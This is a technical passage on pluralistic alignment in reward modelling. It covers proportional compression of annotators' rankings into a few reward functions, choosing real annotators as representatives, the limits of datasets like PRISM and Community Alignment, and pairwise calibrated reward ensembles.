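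Annotators usually seem to differ in more than one way. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators judged model-written text on several dimensions and often disagreed because they valued different qualities, such as narrative clarity or emotional immediacy. The sample is very small, and the paper treats its groups of annotators as exploratory. But methods for personal rewards are consistent with this, since the survey by Halpern and colleagues describes them as placing users in a shared space of few dimensions, not on a single line. The ideal points in PAL, by Chen and colleagues, would give both structures if everything lay on one line, but PAL allows many dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to lose both structures, since Elkind and colleagues give an example with three people and three candidates on a plane where the people's preferences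 form a majority cycle.

Evidence from elections also counts against exact single-peakedness. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) cites experiments in which real voters often did not have single-peaked preferences, though those experiments did not allow for ties. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that found few majority cycles in real elections, but a profile can avoid cycles without fitting either line. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) measured how many voters would have to be deleted to create each structure. In elections based on monthly Spotify data, obtaining a line usually required deleting about ten more voters than removing every trio of voters with cyclic preferences.

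Adding a single person can stop a profile of rankings from being single-peaked. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives the example of a large population that holds only the rankings (a,b,c,d) and (d,c,b,a). This profile is single-peaked until one person with the ranking (a,b,d,c) joins.

The guarantees are less fragile than the single-peaked structure. In that example with k = 2, the original two rankings still meet every pairwise quota. Now suppose x people do not fit the line, and a developer runs the single-peaked algorithm on everyone else. If a preference had t·n/k supporters, at least t·n/k − x of them remain. When x is at most n/k, this is enough to guarantee the preference at least t − 1 output rankings, at most one short of its quota. With 100 people, k = 5 and 20 outliers, a preference that 60 people share still gets at least two rankings instead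 of three. The same calculation applies to positional proportionality and PSC.

However, this method may mainly disadvantage the outliers. If all 20 agree with one another, they are entitled to one output ranking, but the method may give them none. That would be acceptable if they were careless annotators, but not if they were a cultural minority whose preferences depend on something the line leaves out.

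### Weaker guarantees for every profile

Halpern and colleagues also consider relaxing pairwise proportionality so that it is achievable for every profile. One option is to double the number of supporters required, so that t output rankings must place a above b only when at least 2t·n/k people prefer a. Then ⌈k/2⌉ copies of any ranking and ⌊k/2⌋ copies of its reverse suffice. At most n people can prefer a, so t is never required to be more than ⌊k/2⌋, and each order of each pair appears in at least that many rankings.

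This is a very weak guarantee because the output does not depend on the profile at all. Suppose everyone ranks a dangerous answer last and k = 10. A developer could satisfy the relaxed condition with five copies of a ranking that puts this answer first and five copies of its reverse. Five of the ten reward functions would then favor an answer that the whole population rejects. A useful relaxation needs to preserve unanimous preferences exactly or almost exactly.

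Another option is to let the output miss each quota by at most one ranking. With k = 10, nine rankings would have to respect a unanimous preference, and five would have to respect one that 60% of people hold. Halpern and colleagues do not know whether this is always possible.

It is for k = 2 and k = 3. The output for k = 2 can be any one person's ranking and its reverse, and for k = 3 it can also include a second copy of that ranking. All but one of the output rankings respect every unanimous preference. Any other preference has a quota of at most k − 1, so it needs at most one ranking after the reduction, and it has one because every pair appears in both orders. This construction can fail from k = 4, because a preference that three quarters of people hold would need two rankings, and the chosen person may disagree with it.

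A positive answer would matter most for large k, because missing a quota by one changes the represented share by 5 percentage points when k = 20 but by 20 points when k = 5. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues instead limit the average error across pairs, which allows a large error on a few pairs.

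## Choosing representatives from the existing rankings

Most of the methods so far can output rankings that nobody in the profile holds. A developer could instead require every output ranking to belong to a real person. This makes the output easier to interpret, but with only k rankings it may be impossible to meet any of the three guarantees.

### Why a developer might want real rankings

A constructed ranking can meet every quota and still make little sense as a point of view. Suppose responses 1 and 2 are blunt and responses 3 and 4 are tactful. Half the people have the ranking (1,2,3,4), the other half have (3,4,1,2), and k = 2. The table-filling algorithm can return (1,4,3,2) and (3,2,1,4), which meet every positional quota. Both rankings put one blunt and one tactful response in the top two, although every person ranks both responses of one style above both of the other. PSC excludes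 this output, but only choosing from the existing rankings guarantees that somebody holds each chosen ranking.

Clustering has a similar distinction between k-means, which represents each cluster by the average of its members, and k-medoids, which represents it by one of those members. *Recovery guarantees for exemplar-based clustering* (2013) illustrates this with photographs of faces, where the k-means centres are blurred averages and the medoids are actual faces from the dataset. *BanditPAM++* (2023) gives interpretability as a main reason to prefer medoids, since an analyst can inspect each one. *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) chooses medoids for the same reason when clustering tables of people's pairwise judgments. A developer who chose an existing ranking as a representative could similarly look up the annotator's other answers or ask for the reasons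 behind the ranking.

Choosing real people as representatives also links rankings across prompts. If an algorithm constructs five rankings for one prompt and five for another, nothing determines which rankings from the two sets belong together. A reward function has to cover both prompts, and a network can learn such a function from all of a chosen person's rankings. Halpern and colleagues suggest that output rankings may have to come from a restricted class that corresponds to learnable reward functions. People's own rankings are a natural starting point, although they include people's mistakes.

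### Four people and six responses

Halpern and colleagues give an example with n = 4, m = 6 and k = 2 in which none of the three guarantees holds if the representatives must come from the existing rankings.

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| P1 | (3,4,2,5,1,6) |
| P2 | (3,4,5,2,6,1) |
| P3 | (4,3,2,5,6,1) |
| P4 | (4,3,5,2,1,6) |

Everyone ranks responses 3 and 4 at the top, 2 and 5 in the middle, and 1 and 6 at the bottom. People differ only in the order within each pair, and exactly two people support each order. Since n/k is 2, two supporters are enough to claim one output ranking. The table lists a claim of each kind for every pair of people.

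| Only supporters | Positional claim | Pairwise claim | PSC claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 3 is first | 3 above 4 | {3} on top |
| P3, P4 | 4 is first | 4 above 3 | {4} on top |
| P1, P3 | 2 is in the top three | 2 above 5 | {2,3,4} on top |
| P2, P4 | 5 is in the top three | 5 above 2 | {3,4,5} on top |
| P1, P4 | 1 is in the top five | 1 above 6 | {1,2,3,4,5} on top |
| P2, P3 | 6 is in the top five | 6 above 1 | {2,3,4,5,6} on top |

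If we choose P1 and P2, response 4 never comes first, and all three claims of P3 and P4 fail. The same happens with any other pair, because the two people we leave out always share a preference that neither chosen person holds.

A constructed ranking that nobody holds, (4,3,5,2,6,1), solves the problem when paired with P1's ranking. The two rankings order each of the three pairs of responses in opposite ways, so together they meet every quota of all three guarantees.

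These preferences are single-peaked when the responses are ordered from 1 to 6, so single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a valid choice of existing rankings. Single-crossing preferences do guarantee one for pairwise proportionality and PSC, because the earlier method of taking people at regular intervals finds it. They do not guarantee one for positional proportionality, since Halpern and colleagues give a single-crossing example with four people and 14 candidates in which every choice of two existing rankings fails.

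Another solution is to add a third real ranking. Any three of the four people include at least one member of every pair, so they meet all the quotas we calculated for k = 2.

### Positional representation

Procaccia and colleagues study how many existing rankings are enough. Their rankings come from evaluation metrics, but their results apply equally to people who rank responses.

As before, r(c, ℓ) is the number of all n rankings that have candidate c in the top ℓ ranks. Let r_K(c, ℓ) be the same count for the chosen subset K. Positional representation for group size g requires

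r_K(c, ℓ) ≥ ⌊r(c, ℓ)/g⌋

for every candidate c and every rank ℓ.

When g = n/k, this is the earlier positional guarantee, except that K can contain more than k rankings. K must contain at least ⌊n/g⌋ rankings, because every ranking places every candidate in its top m.

### The colouring algorithm

Procaccia and colleagues find a suitable subset with a greedy algorithm.

1. Write the rankings as columns side by side. Read the table row by row, starting with the top rank.
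2. Count how often each candidate appears. Whenever a candidate has appeared g times, give those g entries a new colour and restart its count at zero.
3. Choose the ranking that contains the most colours not yet in any chosen ranking.
4. Repeat step 3 until the chosen rankings contain every colour.

Each colour marks a group of g people who can jointly claim one representative. If at least t·g rankings have a candidate in their top ℓ, the algorithm has created at least t colours for that candidate by row ℓ. Each ranking contains the candidate only once, so these groups don't overlap, and covering all their colours requires at least t different rankings with the candidate in their top ℓ.

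In the four-person example with g = 2, the first row creates one colour for P1 and P2, who put response 3 first, and another for P3 and P4, who put response 4 first. The full table has 12 colours, and each pair of people shares two. Each ranking contains six colours, so we can start with any of them, say P1. Six colours remain, and each of the other rankings contains four of them. If we choose P2 next, both P3 and P4 contain the last two colours, so either one completes the subset. The algorithm uses three rankings, which is the minimum here.

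### How many real rankings are enough

The number of rankings that the algorithm chooses has a limit that does not depend on the size of the population. There are at most m·n/g colours, and each appears in g of the n rankings. Some ranking must therefore contain at least a fraction g/n of the colours still uncovered. After about (n/g)·ln m choices, at most n/g colours remain, and each further choice covers at least one. The total is at most about

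(n/g)(1 + ln m).

With 100 people, eight responses and g = 20, k is 5 and the formula gives about 15 rankings. Following the argument in whole numbers gives a slightly lower figure. Of the 40 colours, at most 32 remain after the first choice, 25 after the second and 20 after the third, and none can remain after the thirteenth. So 13 real rankings are always enough, compared with five constructed ones. The figure is the same for a million people if g is 200,000.

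Some profiles need many extra rankings. Procaccia and colleagues construct profiles in which every group of g people has a claim that nobody outside the group supports. A valid subset must include someone from each group, so it can leave out at most g − 1 people. With six people and g = 2, a valid subset needs five real rankings, compared with three constructed ones. The construction uses 30 candidates in this case, and 990 for twelve people with g = 4. Short lists of responses can't contain so many separate conflicts, although the four-person example shows that six responses are enough to require some extra rankings.

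The colouring argument also works for any other groups a developer wants to represent, such as speakers of different languages. If each group is the people who share a preference between two responses, the argument covers the pairwise quotas. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the two quotas for each pair add up to at most 5, so there are at most 140 colours. By the same whole-number argument, 18 real rankings are always enough. This is consistent with the impossibility result for pairwise proportionality, which applies when only k output rankings are allowed.

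However, the extra rankings make the guaranteed quota a smaller share of the output. A preference that 60% of people hold has a quota of 3, which is 60% of five rankings but only 17% of 18. If an answer is chosen by a vote across the 18 rankings, the 60% could easily lose. Unanimous preferences are safer with real rankings, because every chosen person shares them.

### Limiting over-representation

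To limit over-representation, a developer can use the two-sided condition that Procaccia and colleagues call positional proportionality. It requires

| r(c, ℓ)/n − r_K(c, ℓ)/|K| | ≤ ε

for every candidate c and every rank ℓ, where |K| is the number of chosen rankings. If 20% of people rank a response first and ε is 0.04, between 16% and 24% of the chosen rankings must do so.

This condition makes the subset suitable for any voting rule that awards points by position, with 1 point for first place, 0 for last and never more for a lower position than a higher one. Borda's rule and a simple count of first places are both rules of this kind. Under such a rule, each candidate's average score in the subset is within ε of its average in the population, so a candidate that leads all others by more than 2ε in the population also wins in the subset.

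A subset of about ln(2m)/ε² rankings is always enough, which can be proved by choosing the rankings at random. For one candidate and one rank, the probability of an error above ε is at most 2·exp(−2|K|ε²), which is at most 1/(2m²) for a subset of this size. There are m² combinations of candidate and rank, so the probability of such an error in at least one of them is at most one half. A developer can therefore draw people at random, check the result and draw again if necessary.

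For eight responses and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 277 people. Halving ε to 0.05 raises this to 1,109. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) describes a similar problem, how many randomly chosen voters it takes to represent a population, as a central question in designing citizens' assemblies.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that some profiles require more than ln(m)/(288ε²) rankings. The two formulas grow at the same rate as ε shrinks, but they differ by a factor of about 300, so a particular profile may need far fewer than 277 rankings. We can search for the smallest valid subset with integer programming, using a variable for each ranking that is 1 if we choose it and 0 otherwise. This may be slow on large problems, since finding the smallest subset is NP-hard when the groups can be arbitrary.

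### Tests on benchmarks and hospital ratings

Procaccia and colleagues compared their methods with three subsets already in use. Two are BIG-bench Lite and HELM Lite, which are shorter versions of large collections of tests for language models. The third is the selection of federal safety measures that the organisation Cal Hospital Compare uses to recognise hospitals in California.

| Case | Rankings available | Alternatives ranked | Existing subset |
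|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 141 tasks | 120 model configurations | 24 tasks |
| HELM | 34 test scenarios | 67 models | 7 scenarios |
| Cal Hospital Compare | 50 safety measures | 282 hospitals | 12 measures |

In all three cases, the greedy algorithm found a smaller subset than the existing one and achieved positional representation for a smaller group size. It also used far fewer rankings than the worst-case bound, although integer programming did even better when g was small. For the two-sided condition, integer programming also found smaller subsets with lower errors than the existing ones. A developer can also keep a trusted subset and add to it. For example, adding fewer than five measures to the hospital selection made a much smaller ε possible.

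These results show that the worst-case bounds are pessimistic for real data. They are weaker evidence that the existing subsets are poor, because the new subsets were optimised for the same conditions used in the comparison. Cal Hospital Compare chose its measures over 18 months with many stakeholders, who presumably cared about more than matching the full set of rankings. The HELM comparison uses only the seven scenarios that its short version shares with the older full version, and Procaccia and colleagues had to assume that the short version was meant to be representative.

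They also acknowledge that a subset chosen on today's models may not represent the full set on future ones. Similarly, a subset of people chosen on some prompts may not represent the population on others. For example, thirteen annotators who represent a population on a question about cooking may all have similar views on religion.

A developer can reduce this risk by using many prompts at once to choose people. The required number of people grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and ε = 0.1, the random-sampling bound rises from 277 people to about 623.

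### Constructing new rankings or using more real ones

For eight responses and quotas based on k = 5, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Quotas to meet | Constructed rankings | Real rankings that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | 5 | 13 |
| PSC | 5 | 13 |
| Pairwise | 5, if a valid output exists | 18 |

The PSC figure follows from the same colouring argument, since the quotas for all sets of one size add up to at most k.

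Constructed rankings seem better when the number of representatives is fixed, as on a committee with five seats, or when each extra reward function requires substantial resources. Thirteen separate 16 GB reward models take up 208 GB, compared with 80 GB for five, which is manageable, but 277 would take 4.4 TB. Real rankings seem better when people need to inspect the representatives, or when each reward function must behave consistently across many prompts. If the representatives will vote, a developer who uses real rankings should also check the two-sided condition.

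Choosing representatives based on 1,000 prompts would require each person to rank the responses to all 1,000. Procaccia and colleagues leave missing data to future work and mention treating unranked alternatives as tied for last. That would be a poor assumption for annotators, who may never have seen the responses they did not rank.

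## What annotation data actually contain

Ranking compression starts from a complete profile, in which every person ranks every response to the same prompt. In real annotation data, however, an annotator usually sees at most a few dozen prompts, judges two to four responses to each, and shares few of these prompts with any other annotator. Halpern and colleagues note that recent datasets contain much more data per person, but even the largest leave most of the profile empty.

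### PRISM and Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, the dataset used in the earlier comparison of personal reward models. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, most of whom held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two on a controversial topic. They wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the first prompt in each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn.

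Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the larger Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four responses at each turn. Some conversations opened with a prompt from a fixed list of 1,146, so that many people would judge the same responses. The annotators wrote all the other prompts themselves.

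| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Turns judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Turns not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median turns per person | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Both projects found plenty of disagreement. PRISM participants chose their own prompts, but some asked almost the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's ratings still differed when the prompt was the same. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning against three others picked at random.

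Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with three answers that expressed different values and one default answer from a Llama model. For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two scales, either from traditional to secular values or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. In every country, people fell on both sides of each scale.

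This does not prove that each person has a consistent outlook. Participants in the United States chose the default answer 61% of the time, and the main analysis leaves those choices out. If these two scales have equal numbers of prompts, a typical US participant's position on each is based on about three choices. With so few choices, people who chose at random would also be spread widely around the middle.

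When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method for most of its responses. Annotators cannot choose an answer they are not offered, so reward functions compressed from their rankings cannot represent a preference for it. But answers written to differ in their values probably divide people more than a model's ordinary answers would.

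### How much of the profile one person covers

Each of Community Alignment's 1,146 fixed prompts has four responses, which form six pairs, for a total of 6,876 pairs. Picking the best response settles only three of the six, because the other three responses remain unordered. Even if all 26 of the median annotator's conversations opened with a fixed prompt, that person would settle 78 pairs, or about 1.1% of the total. Two such annotators with randomly assigned prompts would share 0.6 prompts on average.

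Coverage is even lower in PRISM. A participant who rates four responses to a prompt can order all six pairs, but six opening prompts give that participant at most 36 of about 48,000 pairs, or less than 0.1%. Nobody else judges the same set of responses, so each prompt has only one person's preferences and there is no vote share to preserve.

When only a few annotators judge the same prompt, their votes give only a rough estimate of the true vote share. With ten annotators per prompt, a true share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a sample could easily show an even split or a 70–30 majority.

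### Completing partial rankings

Suppose ten people each pick the best of four responses. Four choose a, three choose b, two choose c and one chooses d. If k = 5, every two people are entitled to one of the five output rankings, so at least two rankings must put a first. The first choices determine this quota but not others. Between four and ten people could have a in their top two, so the quota for rankings with a in the top two could be from 2 to 5. Between four and seven people prefer a to b, so the quota for rankings that put a above b is 2 or 3.

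A developer could complete each person's ranking in any way that fits the recorded choice. Everyone recorded as supporting a claim still supports it in the completed profile, so the algorithms for positional proportionality and PSC still meet every quota that the recorded choices justify. But the invented parts of the rankings also create claims, and these could determine most of the output below first place.

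A reward model could make better guesses about the missing pairs. In the earlier comparison on PRISM, the best method predicted 71% of new users' choices. At that rate, it would get nearly one of the three missing pairs wrong, on average, for each person and prompt. Halpern and colleagues leave open what structure partial rankings would need to provide guarantees about the full preferences.

### From rankings to functions that carry over

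Even with complete rankings, nothing links the output rankings for one prompt to those for another. With k = 5, there are 120 ways to match the rankings for two prompts, and the choice affects what a network learns. Suppose half the population prefers blunt answers, the other half prefers tactful ones, and k = 2. The output for every prompt then contains one ranking of each type. If a developer matches them at random, each reward function is trained on rankings that put blunt answers first for about half the prompts and tactful answers first for the rest. Both functions learn to score the two styles about equally, so neither reflects the disagreement, even though the output for every prompt was proportional.

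Choosing real people as representatives avoids this problem, and personal reward models can supply the rankings those people never gave. The developer can use the models to rank responses to a large set of prompts, then choose k annotators whose reward functions represent the others. Any prediction errors carry over into this choice. Other methods don't need complete rankings. They either fit the reward functions directly to vote shares, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does on four datasets, or estimate hidden groups, if the data are rich enough to identify them.

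Once the rankings are matched, each viewpoint gives up to 6,876 comparisons on the fixed prompts, and a network can fit a Bradley–Terry reward to them. But the guarantees apply to the training rankings, which the network may not reproduce. If three output rankings place a above b and each network has an independent 90% chance of learning this correctly, the chance that all three do is only 73%. To find out whether the functions are still representative on new prompts, the developer has to collect judgments on those prompts from many people.

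### Whether the recorded preferences are stable

All these methods assume that a recorded choice expresses a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position*, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. They compared pairs of scores that the same annotator gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were inconsistent (36%).

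One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that 57% reflected no real preference. They attributed another 32% to preferences formed on the spot, as when someone had to decide whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgment.

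The score changes in PRISM are also less of a problem for ranking compression than they may seem, because compression uses only the order of the responses. Participants rated each response next to others, so its score may change because the alternatives changed. A response that scores 10 on one occasion and 100 on another could come first both times. These tests did not measure how often people reverse the order.

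PluriHarms provides stronger evidence of a problem because some of its prompts were paraphrases of each other. In 17% of these cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering also changes whose views count. Part of that gap could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

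Compression preserves errors along with preferences. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but 10% of the recorded choices are the wrong way round. With k = 10, pairwise proportionality then requires one output ranking to place b above a, although nobody holds that view. More generally, if a share p prefers a and each choice has a probability ε of being reversed, the expected recorded share is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

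With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this gives 68%. For k = 5, the majority's quota falls from four rankings to three.

A developer could estimate the error rate ε by asking people some questions twice. Two independent answers differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so reversals in 32% of repeated questions would imply ε = 0.2, and the developer could then correct the vote shares. This only works if errors are equally likely in both directions, which the PluriHarms results give some reason to doubt. Testing viewpoints on new prompts is another safeguard, because random errors don't help predict the same people's later choices.

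### Different readings of the same question

Some disagreement between annotators comes from ambiguity in the question. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people can defend either answer.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses and was shown to three participants, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. The researchers conclude that choosing a single winner discards valid answers.

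However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The reported figure therefore mainly shows that people were willing to accept several answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for different readings, though the study is too small to show how common such readings are.

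With two output rankings, compression could keep both 1957 and 1963 as top answers. This is better than losing one, but two readings of the question would then look like two sets of preferences. A response that explained both dates might satisfy everyone, but compression cannot create that response if it is not among the candidates. Annotators can also interpret their instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

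### Annotators and the public

A proportional output represents the people in the dataset, who may differ greatly from the public. Zhang and colleagues tried to match the users of generative AI in each country, but 69% of their Indian annotators were men and half of their French annotators had at least some graduate education. People over 55 often needed help by video call, and everyone had to know some English. Zhang and colleagues later selected 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education as well.

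If 20% of the public but only 10% of annotators hold a view, its proportional share of ten output rankings is one instead of two. Weighting the annotators can correct this, but it cannot recover a view that no annotator holds. The algorithms for positional proportionality and PSC also work with weighted annotators because they only add up support.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of annotators matters by letting random groups of PRISM participants select one model for everybody. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that did well for the US sample as a whole, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group chose.

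*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses a remedy from citizens' assemblies, which select their members by sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas. The paper applies sortition to PRISM in two ways.

- **Hard Panel:** The lottery draws 145 people who match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, within a tolerance of 10% for each category. Training uses only their preferences.
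- **Soft Panel:** Training uses everyone's preferences but weights each person by their probability of being drawn.

Among the lotteries that meet the quotas, the method picks the one that maximizes the smallest chance of selection, then the second smallest, and so on. In both versions, a person who made many comparisons gets no extra influence.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them against 75 principles that a representative US panel helped write. They combined the judgments in six ways. The Hard Panel came first every time, the Soft Panel always beat unweighted training, and the differences grew with model size.

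These results suggest that the choice of annotators affects the model, but they don't clearly show that representativeness caused the improvement. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average Hard Panel objective over all possible draws. The Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel could therefore come from the particular panel they drew or from differences in training. The panel also included people outside the United States, because the quotas covered demographics but not location. Each version also trains only one model on pooled preferences, so a minority with the correct weight can still lose every time. A developer could instead compress the 145 panel members' preferences into five rankings, with every 29 people entitled to one.

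### Evidence or authority

Whether annotators need to represent the public depends on why their judgments should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", annotators apply the developer's own standards to more cases than the developer has time to judge. Under "evidence", they help establish a fact about the world or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", they have some right to decide how the model behaves, as representatives of the people it affects.

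For compression, the most important dispute is whether annotators' judgments serve as evidence or carry authority. If they are evidence about whether an answer is true, the developer should look for experts, treat most disagreement as error, and avoid giving the mistaken minority its own reward function. If they are evidence about public opinion, the developer needs to estimate how opinion is divided, so proportional output makes sense and filtering out unreliable answers improves it.

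If annotators are treated as an authority, their answers count because of who they are, even when the developer thinks the answers are wrong. Removing people for inconsistency would look more like taking away their vote. But authority does not automatically support proportionality, since Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disputes. A defender of compression would still have to explain why a minority should get a share of the reward functions on each question.

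Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a developer even though it hires them, chooses the questions and decides how to combine the answers. He says a developer could bind itself to a panel's decisions, just as a government can create an independent agency with power over it. He thinks this would require a random or representative panel and the developer's consent, which is rarely explicit. He recommends separating the aspects of an answer and choosing a suitable role for annotators in each, so that factual accuracy and offensiveness could have different annotators and different methods of combining their judgments.

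Existing datasets fit the authority model poorly. Community Alignment told annotators to rely only on their personal preferences and ignore what the company or other people might value. This rules out extension and gives good evidence of individual tastes. But someone may enjoy blunt answers without wanting a public chatbot to be blunt with everyone. A developer who wants annotators to vote on a shared model should therefore ask them how it should behave.

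## Matching vote shares with a small ensemble

Many datasets record how many annotators preferred each response but not who they were. Developers can't use such data to complete anyone's ranking or choose real people as representatives. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues therefore use only the vote shares. They train a few weighted reward functions so that if 60% of people prefer response a to response b, the functions that score a higher have about 60% of the total weight. They also avoid sorting annotators into groups, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply and narrow groups may provide too little data.

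### The calibration error

Call the k reward functions r₁, …, r_k and their weights α₁, …, α_k. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. Let p(x, a, b) be the vote share for response a over response b to prompt x. The matching share of the ensemble is

p̂(x, a, b) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, a) > rⱼ(x, b)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared gap,

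E[(p̂(x, a, b) − p(x, a, b))²],

over prompts from a chosen distribution and pairs of responses that a base language model produces for them. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if its calibration error is at most ε.

In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha gives an example in which two people rank three options (a,b,c) and a third person ranks them (b,a,c). A single reward function that ranks (a,b,c) is off by 1/3 on the vote share for a over b and correct on the other two pairs, so its calibration error is (1/3)²/3, about 0.037. Adding a second function that ranks (b,a,c), with a weight of 2/3 on the first function and 1/3 on the second, reduces the error to zero.

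An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, but the gaps can be very uneven. An ensemble that matches 96% of pairs exactly and misses the other 4% by 50 points also has an error of 0.01. Responses that the base model rarely produces have little effect on the error.

### Matching every share exactly

For one prompt with m responses, a small weighted ensemble can match every vote share exactly. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs of responses, so we can write each person's ranking as a list of that many zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the first response of the pair ranks higher. The population's vote shares are the average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. The ensemble therefore needs at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 reward functions, one for each selected ranking. For eight responses,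 the limit is 29, regardless of the population's size.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such an ensemble is nevertheless NP-hard, even for one prompt with every vote share known exactly. The difficulty is in telling which tables of vote shares are possible. For example, 90% of people can't prefer a to b while 90% prefer b to c and 90% prefer c to a. Those shares add up to 270%, but any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the total can't exceed 200%. A fast algorithm for finding perfect ensembles would also give us a fast test of whether a table is possible, because we could run it on the table and check whether the output matches.

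The possible tables form a convex set whose corners are single rankings. A fast membership test for such a set gives a fast way to minimise any linear function over it. One such function counts the arrows in a network that point backwards when we put the nodes in a given order. Minimising this count is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard and closely related to finding a Kemeny ranking.

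Despite the hardness, exact matching is practical for short lists of responses. With eight responses, a standard linear program can find suitable weights on the 40,320 possible rankings. A bigger problem is that exact matching does not compress much when the functions must cover many prompts. The fixed prompts in Community Alignment give 6,876 pairs, so the upper bound from Carathéodory's theorem is 6,877 reward functions, more than the dataset's 3,603 annotators.

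### Why a few reward functions are enough

If a small average error is allowed, the number of reward functions needed does not depend on the number of prompts, responses or people. Halpern and colleagues prove this by random sampling. They assume that each person has a reward function that reproduces their preferences. They then choose k people at random, allowing repeats, and give each chosen person's reward function a weight of 1/k.

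Consider one pair with vote share p. The number T of chosen people who prefer a follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. Its average is kp and its variance is kp(1 − p), so

E[(T/k − p)²] = p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

The last step holds because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. The same limit applies to every pair, and so to the average over pairs. If random draws have an average error of at most 1/(4k), at least one draw has an error that small. So 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are always enough to achieve an error of at most ε.

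| Reward functions | Error at most | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 35 points |
| 8 | 0.031 | 18 points |
| 25 | 0.010 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

Halving the typical gap takes four times as many functions, so adding more soon stops being worthwhile. These are worst-case figures, and some populations need fewer functions.

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but the sampling requires individual people's reward functions, which a developer with only vote shares doesn't have. If annotators' identities are available, personal reward models could stand in for those functions.

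### Why this is compatible with the impossibility of exact quotas

Pairwise proportionality, which sets a quota for each preference between two responses, is sometimes impossible. Calibration is always achievable because it limits the average error, not the worst error. In the profile of four people and 24 candidates that Halpern and colleagues constructed for *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, no two rankings meet every quota, but the rankings of P1 and P3 fail on only four of the 276 pairs.

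| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Squared error on each |
|---|---|---|
| All four people agree | 48 | 0 |
| Three against one | 136 | 0.0625 |
| Two against two, P1 and P3 differ | 88 | 0 |
| Two against two, P1 and P3 agree | 4 | 0.25 |

The four failures are the pairs 3 and 4, 9 and 10, 15 and 16, and 21 and 22. With equal weights, the average error is 0.034, well below the limit of 0.125 for k = 2. Most of this error comes from pairs that break no quota. When three of four people prefer one response, two equally weighted rankings can represent 50% or 100% but not 75%. This gap doesn't break a quota because quotas are rounded down.

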